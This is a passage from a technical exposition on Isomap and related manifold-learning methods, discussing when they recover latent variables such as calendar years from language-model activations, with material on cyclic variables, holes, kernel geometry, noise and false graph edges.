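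If a manifold is isometric to a convex region of flat space, continuum Isomap provably recovers it exactly. A region is convex if it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. Let s and t be the coordinates of two points in that region, and let c be the average position. The geodesic distance between the two points is |s − t|, so the same cancellation as in ordinary MDS turns the squared distances into the dot product (s − c)·(t − c). The d leading eigenfunctions are then the original coordinates measured from c, up to a rotation or reflection.

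The theorem holds for any sampling density. If a set of prompts mentions recent years more often, the centre c moves, but plain Isomap doesn't stretch the recent years as the conformal version does. For finite samples, *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration* (2018) links the two guarantees with an error bound for the whole procedure, again for manifolds isometric to a convex region.

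In geometry, a manifold is flat if every small patch of it is isometric to a piece of Euclidean space. A rolled sheet of paper is bent but still flat, because rolling doesn't stretch it. A hemisphere isn't flat. If its radius is 1, every point on the equator is π/2 from the pole, measured along the surface, and the equator's circumference is 2π, or about 6.28. On a flat sheet, a circle with radius π/2 has a circumference of about 9.87, so any flat map of the hemisphere must either shrink the distances from the pole or stretch the equator.

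The general test for a surface in three dimensions is its Gaussian curvature, the product of its greatest and least bending at a point. Gauss proved in 1827 that isometries preserve this product. For a rolled sheet, one of the two is zero, so the product is zero, as for a flat sheet. For a hemisphere of radius 1, the product is 1 everywhere.

Isomap can recover some manifolds with more complicated curvature than a Swiss roll if the surrounding space has at least two more dimensions than the manifold. Trosset and Büyükbaş conclude that no such manifold is recoverable, but this is true only when the surrounding space has just one more dimension. Activation spaces have hundreds more. For example, the surface with points (cos u, sin u, cos v, sin v) in four dimensions bends in both the u and v directions, yet a small step has length √(du² + dv²), as on a flat sheet. If u and v each run from 0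 to π, the surface is isometric to a square, so Isomap can recover it. A network could therefore bend two variables at once, each in its own dimensions, and Isomap could still recover them.

When a manifold isn't flat, Isomap can only approximate the distances along it. Trosset and Büyükbaş compare this to drawing a map of the Earth, since no flat map of a hemisphere can preserve all the distances on the globe. They took 10,000 points on the coastlines of the Western Hemisphere, calculated the distances between them over the globe, and drew a plausible map from those distances alone. To do this they used a form of MDS that minimises the sum of squared differences between the distances on the map and those on the globe. They recommend using it in Isomap too, in place of classical MDS, which fits dot products and only indirectly fits distances.

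Zha and Zhang bound the distortion in Isomap's output. If the squared geodesic distance always lies between μ₁ and μ₂ times the squared distance in the latent coordinates, the output is a linear function of those coordinates plus an error proportional to μ₂ − μ₁. Isomap therefore recovers a small patch of a sphere almost correctly. Zha and Zhang also note that a manifold not isometric to a flat space has infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues, so keeping any finite number of coordinates loses some information.

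These problems don't arise for a curve with two ends. If two points lie at distances s and t from one end, measured along the curve, the geodesic distance between them is |s − t|. This is also the ordinary distance between s and t on a straight line, so the curve is isometric to a straight segment, however it winds through activation space. A segment is convex, so Isomap recovers each point's distance along the curve. Whether that distance is proportional to the year depends on the network.

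### Closed loops and cyclic variables

A loop is also flat, since any short piece of it is isometric to a piece of a line, but the whole loop is not isometric to any part of flat space. To work out what MDS does with a loop, Trosset and Büyükbaş placed 200 evenly spaced points on a circle with circumference 2, and another 200 on a thin rectangle, 0.1 by 0.9, with the same perimeter. The distances measured around the edge are identical for the two shapes, so Isomap can't distinguish them.

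The matrix B of supposed dot products has 100 positive eigenvalues, one zero and 99 negative ones. The positive eigenvalues add up to 50 and the negative ones to −16.7. Two coordinates account for 40.5 of the 50, or 81%, and in those coordinates the points lie on a circle.

These numbers follow from the symmetry of the loop. The eigenvectors are waves that go through m complete cycles around it, and for 200 points the eigenvalue for m cycles is very nearly

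200 (−1)^(m+1) / (π²m²).

Odd values of m give positive eigenvalues and even values give negative ones. Each m from 1 to 99 has two waves, a sine and a cosine, while m = 100 has only one, so there are 100 positive eigenvalues and 99 negative ones. The first two coordinates have m = 1 and account for 8/π², or 81%, of the sum of the positive eigenvalues for any evenly and densely sampled loop. The next two have m = 3, so if Isomap is run with four coordinates, the points go around three times in the last two. A reader might mistake this by-product of the method for a feature of the network.

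Isomap's circle has radius 0.45, compared with 0.32 for a real circle of circumference 2. Opposite points, which should be 1 apart, are 0.90 apart in a straight line. Neighbouring points are about 41% too far apart, as in the earlier loop of four points.

For weekdays, the graph distances around an ideal seven-day loop are 1, 2 and 3. B has eigenvalues 8.38, 0.41 and −1.79, each occurring twice, and a zero. Isomap's two coordinates put the days at the corners of a regular heptagon, where days one, two and three steps apart are 1.34, 2.42 and 3.02 apart. The longest distance is 2.25 times the shortest, the same ratio as for straight-line distances between seven evenly spaced points on a circle. So if the weekday activations already lie evenly on a circle, Isomap's coordinates are no better than PCA's.

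The graph distances are still correct. For a cyclic variable, it is better to read distances from the graph or use the angle around Isomap's circle, which increases evenly with the day. Embedding in one dimension is worse than embedding in two because it flattens the circle.

A neat ring in Isomap's output is also weak evidence that the activations lie on a circle. It shows that the graph is a loop with roughly equal steps. The loop in activation space could be a thin rectangle or a much more contorted shape, and the negative eigenvalues would be the same.

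### The dispute over holes

A sheet with a hole is flat but not convex. Donoho and Grimes (2003), in *Hessian eigenmaps*, argue that such shapes are common and that Isomap doesn't recover them correctly. One of their examples uses images of two balls. Four numbers describe the positions of the balls, but the balls can't overlap, so part of the four-dimensional region is missing. Haphazard data collection can also leave holes, and Donoho and Grimes see no reason why natural data should fill a convex region.

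Donoho and Grimes compared Isomap with their own method, Hessian eigenmaps, on 600 points from a Swiss roll with a rectangular piece cut out of the middle. Isomap enlarged the hole and warped the sheet around it, while Hessian eigenmaps recovered the sheet almost perfectly, including the hole.

Hessian eigenmaps avoids long distances altogether. It uses the fact that the coordinates of a flat sheet are functions with no curvature, so all their second derivatives are zero. Donoho and Grimes prove that if a manifold is locally isometric to a connected open region of d-dimensional flat space, convex or not, the only such functions are constants, the d coordinates and combinations of these. The algorithm finds them as follows:

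1. For each data point, find its k nearest neighbours and use PCA on them to get d local coordinates.
2. In each neighbourhood, set up a least-squares fit that estimates the second derivatives of any function from its values at the data points.
3. Add up the squared second derivatives over all neighbourhoods. This gives an N × N matrix that measures how curved a function is.
4. Take the eigenvectors with the d + 1 smallest eigenvalues. One is constant, and the other d give the coordinates.

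Most entries of the matrix are zero, so the method is practical for larger data sets than full Isomap is. Its main weakness is that second derivatives are difficult to estimate from sparse or high-dimensional data. In d dimensions, each fit has 1 + d + d(d + 1)/2 terms, which is 3 for a curve, 6 for a surface and 66 in ten dimensions, and every neighbourhood needs at least that many points. The method also doesn't straighten a closed loop. The only functions on a loop whose second derivative is zero everywhere are constants, because a function with a constant nonzero slope can't return to its starting value.

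Zha and Zhang agree with the diagnosis. They point out that a rolled sheet of paper can be flattened whatever its outline, so Isomap fails because it relies on long distances. In their test on a broken ring, Isomap failed and a different local method succeeded.

Trosset and Büyükbaş dispute whether Isomap fails on the Swiss roll with a hole. They generated 600 points on a flat square sheet, 3.5 on each side, with a hole 0.8 wide and 1.5 high. They then gave MDS the exact geodesic distances instead of estimates from a graph, and the output still had an enlarged hole, so the graph is not the cause. Two points at the middle of the hole's left and right edges are 0.8 apart in a straight line, but the shortest path on the sheet goes around the hole and has length 2.3. To approximate this distance, MDS has to push the two sides apart. Trosset and Büyükbaş argue that Isomap's purpose is to represent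 geodesic distances, and that its result could therefore count as a "resounding success".

The two sides agree on what Isomap computes but disagree on its purpose. For recovering a latent variable, Donoho and Grimes have the better argument, because the enlarged hole makes the coordinates wrong. Imagine that a network's activations for city names form a rolled-up but otherwise accurate map. No city lies in the middle of the Black Sea, so routes through the graph would follow the coast, and Isomap would make the sea too wide. This error would come from where people build cities, not from how the network represents distance. A local method would be a better choice, or plain PCA if the map isn't rolled up.

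Trosset and Büyükbaş's reading is more useful when no input can produce activations in the hole. The length of the path around the hole then describes the shape of the cloud, and a local method that draws the two sides close together hides the hole. Isomap's output looks the same whether the hole is a real limit on the activations or only a gap in the sample. Telling the two apart requires looking for inputs whose latent values fall in the gap and checking where their activations land.

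## When distance along the manifold measures the latent variable

Isomap recovers the distance between two activations along a curve without using the dates those activations encode. These distances are proportional to elapsed time only if the network represents each additional year by the same distance along the curve.

Let φ(z) be the activation for the latent value z. As z increases, φ(z) moves along the curve at speed |φ′(z)|, in units of activation distance per year. The distance along the curve between the activations for a and b is the integral of this speed from a to b. This distance is proportional to b − a for every pair only if the speed is constant, and denser sampling does not change the speed.

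### Measuring path length with a kernel

Inner products between activations are enough to calculate this speed. Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy prove this in a general form in *Matrix factorisation and the interpretation of geodesic distance* (2021). They start with a table of similarities between items, such as correlations between the temperatures of cities, and assume that the entry for items i and j is f(zᵢ, zⱼ) plus noise. Both the latent values and the function f, called a kernel, are unknown. They use an eigendecomposition to turn the table into vectors whose inner products approximate its entries, then run Isomap on those vectors. With activations we already have the vectors, and the kernel is f(z, z′) = φ(z)·φ(z′). Every map φ has such a kernel, so we don't need to assume that one exists.

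Let H_z be the matrix of mixed second derivatives of f, with entries

H_z(i, j) = ∂²f / ∂xᵢ∂yⱼ, evaluated at x = y = z.

If the latent variable has one dimension, H_z is a single number. The theorem has two conditions:

- For any two different values x and y, there is some value a with f(x, a) ≠ f(y, a).
- f has continuous second derivatives, and H_z is positive definite everywhere, so a small step in any direction has positive length.

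Under these conditions φ is a homeomorphism, and if the latent value follows a smooth path z(t) from t = 0 to t = 1, the corresponding path through the activations has length

∫₀¹ √( ż(t)ᵀ H_z(t) ż(t) ) dt,

where ż(t) is the rate of change of z and H_z(t) is the matrix at the point z(t).

The formula follows from the squared distance between two activations, which is f(x, x) + f(y, y) − 2f(x, y). For a small step dz, this is dzᵀH_z dz plus smaller terms. In one dimension, differentiating φ(x)·φ(y) once in each argument and setting x = y = z gives φ′(z)·φ′(z), so H_z is the squared speed. The proof divides the path into short pieces and shows that the total contribution of the smaller terms goes to zero as the pieces shrink.

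*Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2023) traces the matrix to work on kernels by Burges and by Amari and Wu, both in 1999. Whiteley and his co-authors later proved that it governs geodesic distance, which Isomap estimates.

### A kernel that preserves spacing and one that doesn't

Suppose that inner products between year activations follow a Gaussian kernel of width ℓ,

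f(z, z′) = exp(−(z − z′)² / 2ℓ²).

The mixed second derivative is (1/ℓ² − (z − z′)²/ℓ⁴) f(z, z′), which equals 1/ℓ² when z = z′. The speed is therefore 1/ℓ everywhere, and the distance along the curve is |z − z′|/ℓ. Isomap recovers the year up to scale. With a width of 10 years, the distances are:

| Years apart | Distance along the curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
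| 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 3.00 | 1.41 |
| 99 | 9.90 | 1.41 |

The activations are nearly perpendicular at a gap of either 30 or 99 years, so distinguishing the two gaps requires the distance along the curve rather than the straight-line distance.

Suppose f(x, y) = x²y², with latent values between 1 and 2. The mixed derivative is 4xy, so H_z = 4z² and the speed is 2z. The distance between the activations for a and b is b² − a² when b is larger, so Isomap returns z², shifted to have mean zero, instead of z. The value 1.5, halfway between the ends, lands only 42% of the way along. Isomap gets the spacing wrong even with exact distances and unlimited data, and even though the activations lie on a straight line, since φ(z) = z².

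Both conditions would fail if z ran from −1 to 1. The values −0.5 and 0.5 would have the same activation, which would break the first condition, and the speed would fall to zero at z = 0, which would break the second.

### Why order is easier to recover than spacing

In one dimension, Isomap's coordinate is ψ(z), the integral of √H_z from the lowest latent value up to z. Because H_z is positive, ψ increases with z. Isomap therefore puts the latent values in the right order, up to reversal, for any kernel that satisfies the two conditions. Recovering their spacing also requires H_z to be constant, which it isn't for most kernels.

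Whiteley and colleagues turn this into a check that doesn't require knowing the kernel. They took correlations between the daily temperatures of 2,211 cities over 1,450 days and ran Isomap with one output coordinate. The coordinate rose steadily with latitude but not with longitude. They conclude that latitude is a plausible latent variable behind the correlations, and suggest that averaging over a whole day may hide the effect of longitude. If a coordinate computed from a network's activations rose steadily with the year in the same way, that would show that the network keeps years in order, but not that it spaces them evenly.

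With two latent variables, the recovered map can also be distorted more in one direction than another. If the kernel depends only on the difference x − y, then H_z is the same everywhere, and Isomap recovers the variables up to a linear transformation (assuming a convex set of values), so a map of cities might come out stretched from north to south. If the kernel depends only on the length of x − y, then H_z is a multiple of the identity matrix, and Isomap recovers the variables up to a scaled isometry.

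In a simulation, Whiteley and his co-authors placed points on a square grid and linked pairs at random, with a probability based on the cosines of the differences between their coordinates. The formula predicts that distances along the manifold will be half the distances on the grid. Isomap's estimates roughly matched this prediction, and the error in the recovered grid shrank as the network grew from 100 to 6,400 points.

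### The latent metric space model

Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2022), in *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data*, explain why high-dimensional data might lie near such a manifold in the first place. Their latent metric space model gives entry j of data point i as

Yᵢⱼ = Xⱼ(Zᵢ) + σEᵢⱼ.

Here Zᵢ is the latent value, drawn from a closed and bounded metric space, and σEᵢⱼ is noise. Each Xⱼ is a random function of the latent value, independent of the others. GPT-2 small would have 768 such functions, one for each entry of the activation. The kernel f(z, z′) is the expected value of Xⱼ(z)Xⱼ(z′), averaged over all the entries. With many entries, the random differences between them average out, and the principal component scores of the data lie close to the points φ(Zᵢ). The manifold results from this averaging, so it doesn't have to be assumed.

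In this model, preserving the order of latent values requires weaker conditions than preserving their spacing. If f is continuous and distinguishes different values, φ is a homeomorphism. The length formula also requires f to have derivatives, and a scaled isometry requires a kernel of a special form. Lengths depend only on how f behaves when z and z′ are close, so two kernels that differ completely for distant values can give the same geometry.

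The 2022 proof requires many more entries than data points, which rules out most collections of activations. Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025) weaken this requirement in *How high is 'high'?*. They take the ratio of the total variance of a data point's entries to the largest variance in any one direction, and prove that this ratio only has to be large compared with log n, where n is the number of data points. For 10,000 activations, log n is about 9.2. The requirement is still hard to meet if a few directions dominate, because a direction with a quarter of the total variance limits the ratio to 4.

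The model explains how manifolds can arise better than it describes any particular network. Training adjusts all the entries of an activation together, so they may not behave like independent random functions, even after allowing for correlations between them.

### The version for language models

Modell and colleagues adapt these results to language models. To the continuous correspondence hypothesis, they add a second hypothesis about cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors scaled to length 1. If d(z, z′) is the distance between two values of the feature, it requires that, for some ε > 0,

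φ(z)·φ(z′) = g(d(z, z′)²) whenever d(z, z′) ≤ ε,

where g has continuous second derivatives and g′(0) < 0. In other words, among nearby values, similarity depends only on distance and falls as distance grows.

The scale factor comes from a short calculation. Since both vectors have length 1,

|φ(z) − φ(z′)|² = 2 − 2g(d²).

A vector has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, so g(0) = 1. Expanding g around zero gives g(d²) = 1 + g′(0)d² plus a term of order d⁴, and so

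|φ(z) − φ(z′)|² = −2g′(0)d² + a term of order d⁴.

For a small step, the distance in activation space is therefore about √(−2g′(0)) times the distance between values. If we cut a path of length L into n equal steps, the error in each step is at most a constant times (L/n)². The total error is at most a constant times L²/n, which goes to zero as n grows. So the path through the activations has length exactly √(−2g′(0)) L. For the Gaussian kernel, g(u) = exp(−u/2ℓ²) and g′(0) = −1/2ℓ², so the factor is 1/ℓ, as before.

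This version needs only distances and paths for the latent variable, not coordinates, so it applies directly to a circle of dates. It is vacuous for a feature with only discrete values, such as weekdays, because no paths connect them.

### Testing the premises

The calculation assumes that every vector has length 1. Residual stream activations vary widely in length, so researchers have to rescale them to meet this assumption. If r(z) is the length of an activation and u(z) its direction, the squared speed is r′(z)² + r(z)²|u′(z)|². The direction could turn at a constant rate from one year to the next, and the years would still be unevenly spaced if the activations for recent years were longer. Whether to rescale is a substantive choice, because the length may carry information.

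The assumption that g is smooth may be false. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) counted how often pairs of words occur near each other in Wikipedia. For months and years, the normalised counts fit an exponential kernel, exp(−|x − y|/σ), which has a sharp peak at x = y. Under this kernel, the straight-line distance between the points for two values a small gap Δ apart is about √(2Δ/σ). Dividing an interval of length L into n steps gives a total distance of about √(2nL/σ), which grows without limit as n increases. The ideal curve therefore has infinite length, and neither H_z nor g′(0) exists.

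With one point per year, the graph distances are still finite, and Isomap spaces the years evenly because neighbouring years are equally far apart. If the data skip some years, Isomap makes the missing stretch too short, because points four years apart are only about twice as far from each other as points one year apart.

We can't tell from counts of months and years whether the peak is sharp, because no two months are less than a month apart. Karkada and colleagues also propose an explanation that would make the peak smooth. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are more common at some times of year, and if their frequency changes smoothly with the season, so does the kernel. In support of this explanation, they found that word embeddings (vectors learned from such counts) still arranged the months in a circle after they removed all co-occurrences between months from the data.

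The most demanding premise is that the same g applies everywhere, so that 1900 and 1901 are as similar as 1998 and 1999. Modell and his co-authors test this by plotting cosine similarity against squared distance for all pairs. If the premise holds, the points should lie on a single curve that falls as distance increases from zero. The Wikipedia counts give some reason to expect this. Karkada and colleagues found that the normalised count for two years depends mainly on the time between them, and they prove that sufficiently large word embeddings inherit this symmetry. The many articles about the two world wars break the symmetry in places, putting kinks in the curve of years. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including rotations of a sphere, and uses it to explain how language models represent the positions of stars.

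GPT-2 small doesn't fit the prediction, because its gaps are wider between recent years than between earlier ones. This doesn't refute the theory, since GPT-2 small was trained on different text and is much deeper than a word embedding model. But it means that symmetry in Wikipedia can't replace a test on the network's own activations.

Preparing the activations can also change the spacing. Modell and his co-authors report that they usually had to project onto a few dimensions before distances matched a simple metric. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, each principal component is a wave in the latent variable. For months, the waves come in sine and cosine pairs of equal size, and keeping whole pairs leaves the speed constant. For years, they don't pair up. If σ is much longer than the whole period, the first three components are proportional to

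sin(πx/2), cos(πx)/2 and sin(3πx/2)/3,

where x runs from −1 to 1. Differentiating these shows that the speed near the 1995 mark of a century is only about 40% of the speed in the middle, and that it falls to zero at the ends. The full kernel treats every year alike, so projection is responsible for all of this unevenness. It makes recent years too close together, which is the opposite of what GPT-2 shows.

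### Reasons for a network to space values unevenly

Training rewards a network for predicting text, so it favors even spacing only if that helps prediction. Modell and his co-authors argue that bending a feature helps linear computation, which gives one reason for uneven spacing. Suppose a later layer needs both z and z², for z between 0 and 1. A curve with z and z² as two of its coordinates provides both, but the speed from those coordinates is √(1 + 4z²), which rises from 1 to 2.24. Another coordinate that changes fastest where these change slowest could even out the speed, but the argument gives no reason for the network to use a dimension that way.

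Training on classification may also make the spacing uneven. Zavatone-Veth and his co-authors measured how much networks magnify small regions of their input space. In very wide networks with random weights, the magnification depends only on distance from the origin. After training on classification tasks, it was greatest near the boundaries between classes, both in small networks and in deep image classifiers. By analogy, if a language model's predictions often depend on whether someone is an adult, its representations of ages 17 and 18 might be unusually far apart. The experiments didn't involve language models, so they give a reason to check the spacing but don't show what it will be.

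*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) considers whether some of the extra curvature comes from arranging related manifolds so that simple maps can compare them. If so, the best shape for the curve of years would depend partly on what else the model compares with years.

Some computations favour even spacing. If the model adds δ years by applying the same rotation to every year's activation, then φ(z + δ) is a rotated copy of φ(z), and the speed at z + δ equals the speed at z. If this holds for every δ, the speed is constant. Calendar arithmetic is therefore one of the better places to look for even spacing, if the model does it by rotation.

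### Choosing a scale after seeing the data

If the marks on the wire are unevenly spaced, we can relabel each one with its distance from one end, so that the differences between labels equal the distances along the wire. This works for any curve of finite length. The curve has speed 1 everywhere on the new scale s = ψ(z), so it is isometric to an interval. A closed loop is isometric to a circle of the same length, with distance measured along the circle.

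The claim that a network represents time isometrically is therefore meaningless until someone specifies how to measure time. Isomap can't distinguish a network that spaces calendar years unevenly from one that evenly spaces a distorted version of the calendar, because both describe the same activations. More generally, Whiteley and his co-authors point out that without assumptions, the data don't determine the kernel, the latent values, or even the number of latent dimensions.

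Modell and his co-authors found that equally spaced calendar years were a poor fit to distances along the manifold in GPT-2 small. The fit became much better when they used log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year the model was released. On this scale, the gap between 1998 and 1999 is 5.8 times the gap between 1900 and 1901.

Fitting the distances to log(2019 − year) gives better evidence than freely relabelling every year would, because the formula is simple and its one constant, 2019, has a meaning outside the activations. But the team adopted the formula after seeing that the gaps between recent years were wide, and many other functions also have wide recent gaps. A high correlation isn't enough to choose between them, since even the year itself has a correlation of −0.98 with log(2019 − year) over the twentieth century. The result is good evidence that the years aren't equally spaced,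 but much weaker evidence that the spacing is logarithmic.

The team also mentions that one could learn the metric from the data, which would help with features such as emotions, where nobody knows what distance to expect. But for a one-dimensional feature, an unrestricted learned metric would always fit perfectly, so the fit would prove nothing.

At each point of a surface, H_z has three independent entries, while a change of coordinates provides only two functions to adjust. A surface, unlike a curve, can therefore have Gaussian curvature, which no relabelling can remove. Whether a surface is flat doesn't depend on the choice of scale, but flatness alone doesn't determine what the flat coordinates mean.

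### Fixing the scale independently

If researchers fix the scale before looking at the activations, isometry becomes testable. Sansford and her co-authors provide an example from neuroscience using grid cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is at any of a regular grid of places. The data covered the activity of about 150 grid cells in a rat, and the rat's position, as it moved around a square enclosure, in 15,000 time bins of 10 milliseconds.

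Sansford and colleagues built one nearest-neighbour graph from the firing rates and another from the positions. They then compared the graph distances with a linear regression, allowing a positive intercept for noise. They tried three measures of physical distance:

1. Ordinary straight-line distance in the enclosure.
2. Distance on a single rhombus-shaped tile, after moving every position onto that tile.
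3. Distance on the same tile with opposite edges joined, so that a path leaving one side re-enters at the other.

The last of these gave the best linear fit. The result is stronger than the one for years in GPT-2, because the positions came from tracking the rat and couldn't be adjusted to fit its neurons. It isn't completely independent, though, because the tile came from an earlier analysis of the same firing data. The team attributes the remaining misfit to errors in the tile's shape.

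A language model has no enclosure to provide a scale for distance, but its output can. To compare activations with output probabilities, Wurgaft and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, |√p − √q|/√2, between two lists of next-token probabilities, p and q. Because this scale comes from the model's output, researchers can't adjust it to suit the activations. But a close match between distance along the curve and Hellinger distance would mean that distance along the curve reflects how much the model's predictions change, which need not be proportional to years.

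Researchers could also test the logarithmic scale for years more fairly by making a prediction about a second model before collecting its activations. If the constant is the release year, a model released in 2025 should space years according to log(2025 − year), and its gap between 1998 and 1999 should be 4.7 times the gap between 1900 and 1901, instead of 5.8.

Another safeguard is to fix the candidate shapes and the strength of evidence required. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) do this for arithmetic in three language models in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*. They calculate how probable the activations are under each of six named shapes, averaging over all the ways the shape could sit in the space, which penalises shapes flexible enough to fit almost anything. To be accepted, a shape must make the data about 150 times as probable as a smooth baseline curve does, and more when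 there are few values. Isomap doesn't produce such a probability, so it can't show whether the data support one shape over another.

The best fit in all 338 of their strongly supported comparisons was either a torus or a "ribbon", a helix whose radius changes with the number. Equal steps in the number generally cover more distance along a ribbon where its radius is larger, so if the activations lie on a ribbon, Isomap would recover the order of the numbers but not their spacing.

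Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a shape comes from the variable researchers have in mind or from a related one. In 23 × 17, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a curve for the digit might be a curve for that intermediate product. They removed the directions associated with a list of related variables and fitted the shapes again. Of 1,330 tests, 81% classified the shape as inherited from the related variables. That figure partly reflects the test's design, because a variable that is a function of a listed one will normally count as inherited. Years are ambiguous in the same way. A sentence about 1934 may also suggest technology, prices and politics, which changed over time, and a curve ordered by any of these would look like a curve of dates.

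## Noise, other features and short circuits in the graph

The theorems on graph distance and spacing mostly assume that every activation lies exactly on the manifold. Real activations don't, because the activation at "1934" depends on the rest of the sentence as well as the year. A language model computes the same activation for the same text, so none of this variation is random. The variation acts like noise when it comes from many small influences spread over thousands of dimensions, and like a second latent variable when it comes from one strong feature.

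### Noise lengthens every edge

Suppose that every coordinate of every activation contains independent noise with standard deviation σ. The difference between two activations then has an extra variance of 2σ² in each coordinate, so in D dimensions

(measured distance)² ≈ (true distance)² + 2σ²D.

Sansford and colleagues prove that this holds for all pairs of points at once, as long as no few directions dominate the variance.

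Llama-3.1-8B has D = 4096, so if σ = 0.01, the extra term is 0.82 and a true step of 0.1 has a measured length of 0.91. The table shows the effect on routes that cross a straight stretch of curve of length 1 in steps of different sizes.

| True step | Measured step | Number of steps | Measured total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.905 | 100 | 90.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.911 | 10 | 9.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.034 | 2 | 2.07 |
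| 1 | 1.349 | 1 | 1.35 |

Noise makes short steps give the least accurate distances instead of the most accurate, and collecting more data makes the steps even shorter. The shortest path through the graph will use the longest edges available, but on a bent curve those edges also underestimate the distance along the curve the most.

Multiplying every distance by nine would be harmless, because the scale of activation space is arbitrary, but noise also distorts the relative spacing of the years. With this much noise, a gap of 0.2 between two years measures only 2% longer than a gap of 0.05, so unevenly spaced years look evenly spaced. If the noise is stronger for some years than for others, those years look further apart than they are. Wide gaps between recent years could therefore mean that sentences about those years are more varied, rather than that the curve moves faster there. Comparing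 the scatter of activations within each year would help distinguish these explanations.

Subtracting 2σ²D from each squared edge length corrects the average but not the individual edges. The noise term varies between pairs with a standard deviation of about 0.018, which is larger than the squared step of 0.01 that we want to measure. This variation also puts neighbours in the wrong order, making a point two steps away appear closer than an adjacent one about 9% of the time.

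Rescaling activations to length 1 doesn't help either. Sansford and colleagues show that noise shrinks cosine similarities, and that it shrinks them all by the same factor if the noiseless vectors have the same length. If that length is 1, the factor in this example is 0.71, so two activations for the same year have a similarity of 0.71 instead of 1.

The intercept in Sansford and colleagues' grid-cell regression is only a partial correction. It accounts for extra length added once per pair of points, but a path through the graph gains extra length at every edge.

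High dimension isn't harmful in itself. Sansford and colleagues simulate 1,000 points from a circle and show that the loop emerges as the number of coordinates rises from 3 to 8 to 20, because each new coordinate carries signal as well as noise. The problem in the table comes from adding noise in 4,096 coordinates to a curve whose size stays fixed.

### Convergence with noisy points

Meila and Zhang describe three families of manifold-learning methods, and only one, principal curves, assumes noise. The modern version moves each point to the ridge where the data are densest. The ridge is slightly off the true curve because noisy points crowd together on the inside of a bend.

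Trosset, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning 1-Dimensional Submanifolds for Subsequent Inference on Random Dot Product Graphs*, give what they believe is the first convergence proof for Isomap with noisy points. Each observed point lies within δ of its true position on a curve, and the graph joins observed points that are within ε + 2δ of each other. To bound a graph distance, they cut a stretch of length ℓ into 2ℓ/ε pieces and pick a data point from each. Noise adds at most 2δ to each step, so the total is at most

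(1 + 4δ/ε) ℓ.

Graph distances converge to true distances if δ and ε both shrink to zero and δ shrinks faster. The proof also requires δ + ε/2 to be less than a third of the branch separation s₀, so that the thickened curve doesn't touch itself.

In the example above, noise moves each activation by about σ√D = 0.64. Keeping the overestimate below 10% requires ε to be 40 times δ, or about 26, and s₀ to be more than 40. These values are far too large for a curve of length 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee until another step removes most of the noise.

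Isomap can still be useful with moderate noise. Trosset and colleagues simulated networks whose nodes had hidden positions along a curve, estimated those positions from the links, and tested whether five nodes had moved a short distance along the curve. A test based on Isomap distances detected the move 96% of the time, compared with 63% for straight-line distances. In the Isomap graph, they joined points up to 1 apart on a curve about 1.95 long, a large radius like those that did better in the table.

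### A second feature in the same activations

Suppose that the activation is a sum of two features, the year and the formality of the sentence, and that the model represents them in perpendicular subspaces. The cloud is then a surface, with one direction for each feature. Squared lengths add for each small step, so squared geodesic distances add too:

d² = d_year² + d_formality².

If the two features vary independently, Isomap gives each its own coordinate and orders the coordinates by variance. If formality covers three times the range of the years, it has nine times the variance and becomes the first coordinate. Someone who keeps only that coordinate will miss the year entirely. If the ranges are equal, any rotation of the two coordinates fits equally well, and even a slight correlation between the features makes Isomap return their sum and difference.

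Local methods can do worse on a long, thin strip. Meila and Zhang describe how methods that take eigenvectors of a neighbourhood graph, including Hessian eigenmaps, may produce a second coordinate that is a function of the first. For example, Laplacian eigenmaps uses the smoothest functions on the graph as coordinates. On a strip three times as long as it is wide, the two smoothest both vary only along its length, so the first two coordinates would both depend only on formality. The plot is a horseshoe-shaped curve, which a reader could easily mistake for a curved feature.

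A third and fourth feature would add more dimensions, and the number of activations needed to cover the manifold would grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Other features change which activations are neighbours well before this growth becomes a problem. The activation for "She married in 1934" may be closer to the one for "She married in 1961" than to the one for "The dam opened in 1934", in which case the graph links sentences by topic and hardly follows the years.

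### One false edge

A short circuit is a false edge between two points that are far apart along the manifold. In a tighter version of the earlier hairpin, with two parallel arms each 10 long and 0.5 apart, the open ends are about 20 apart along the wire. A single false edge between them reduces this distance to 0.5 and shortens the distance for nearly a quarter of all pairs of points. A false edge halfway along the arms causes smaller changes but affects more than 40% of pairs.

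Linking the open ends turns the graph into a loop, so Isomap produces a ring. If positions along the wire encoded the years from 1900 to 1999, the output would suggest that the model represents the century as a cycle.

High-dimensional noise makes false edges harder to exclude. Without noise, a true step has length 0.1 and a false edge between the arms has length 0.5, so any radius between those values separates them. With the noise in the table, the lengths become 0.91 and 1.03, and the radius must fall within that narrower range. The nearest-neighbour rule is less affected because it uses only the order of the distances. But if σ doubles to 0.02, a point across the gap appears closer than a true neighbour about once in 200 comparisons, and a graph of a few thousand points will contain many false edges.

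### The dispute over topological stability

Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002), in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, argued that short circuits make Isomap unreliable. They came from brain imaging, where researchers flatten scans of the folded cortex and check by hand that opposite banks of a fold aren't connected. They added noise to the original 1,000-point Swiss roll, with a standard deviation of 2% of the smallest side of the data's bounding box. With a neighborhood radius of 5, which had worked without noise, Isomap's output was badly folded. A much smaller radius would break the graph into pieces. They argued that choosing one in between requires knowing the manifold's shape, which Isomap is supposed to discover.

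Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford replied that a slightly smaller radius, between 4.3 and 4.6, flattened the same noisy data correctly. To choose a radius without knowing the true shape, they plot the residual variance and the share of points outside the largest connected piece of the graph at each radius, and look for a range where both are low. On the noisy roll, residual variance was 0.25 at a radius of 5 but at most 0.01 between 3.5 and 4.6. Without noise, the good range extended to 6.2.

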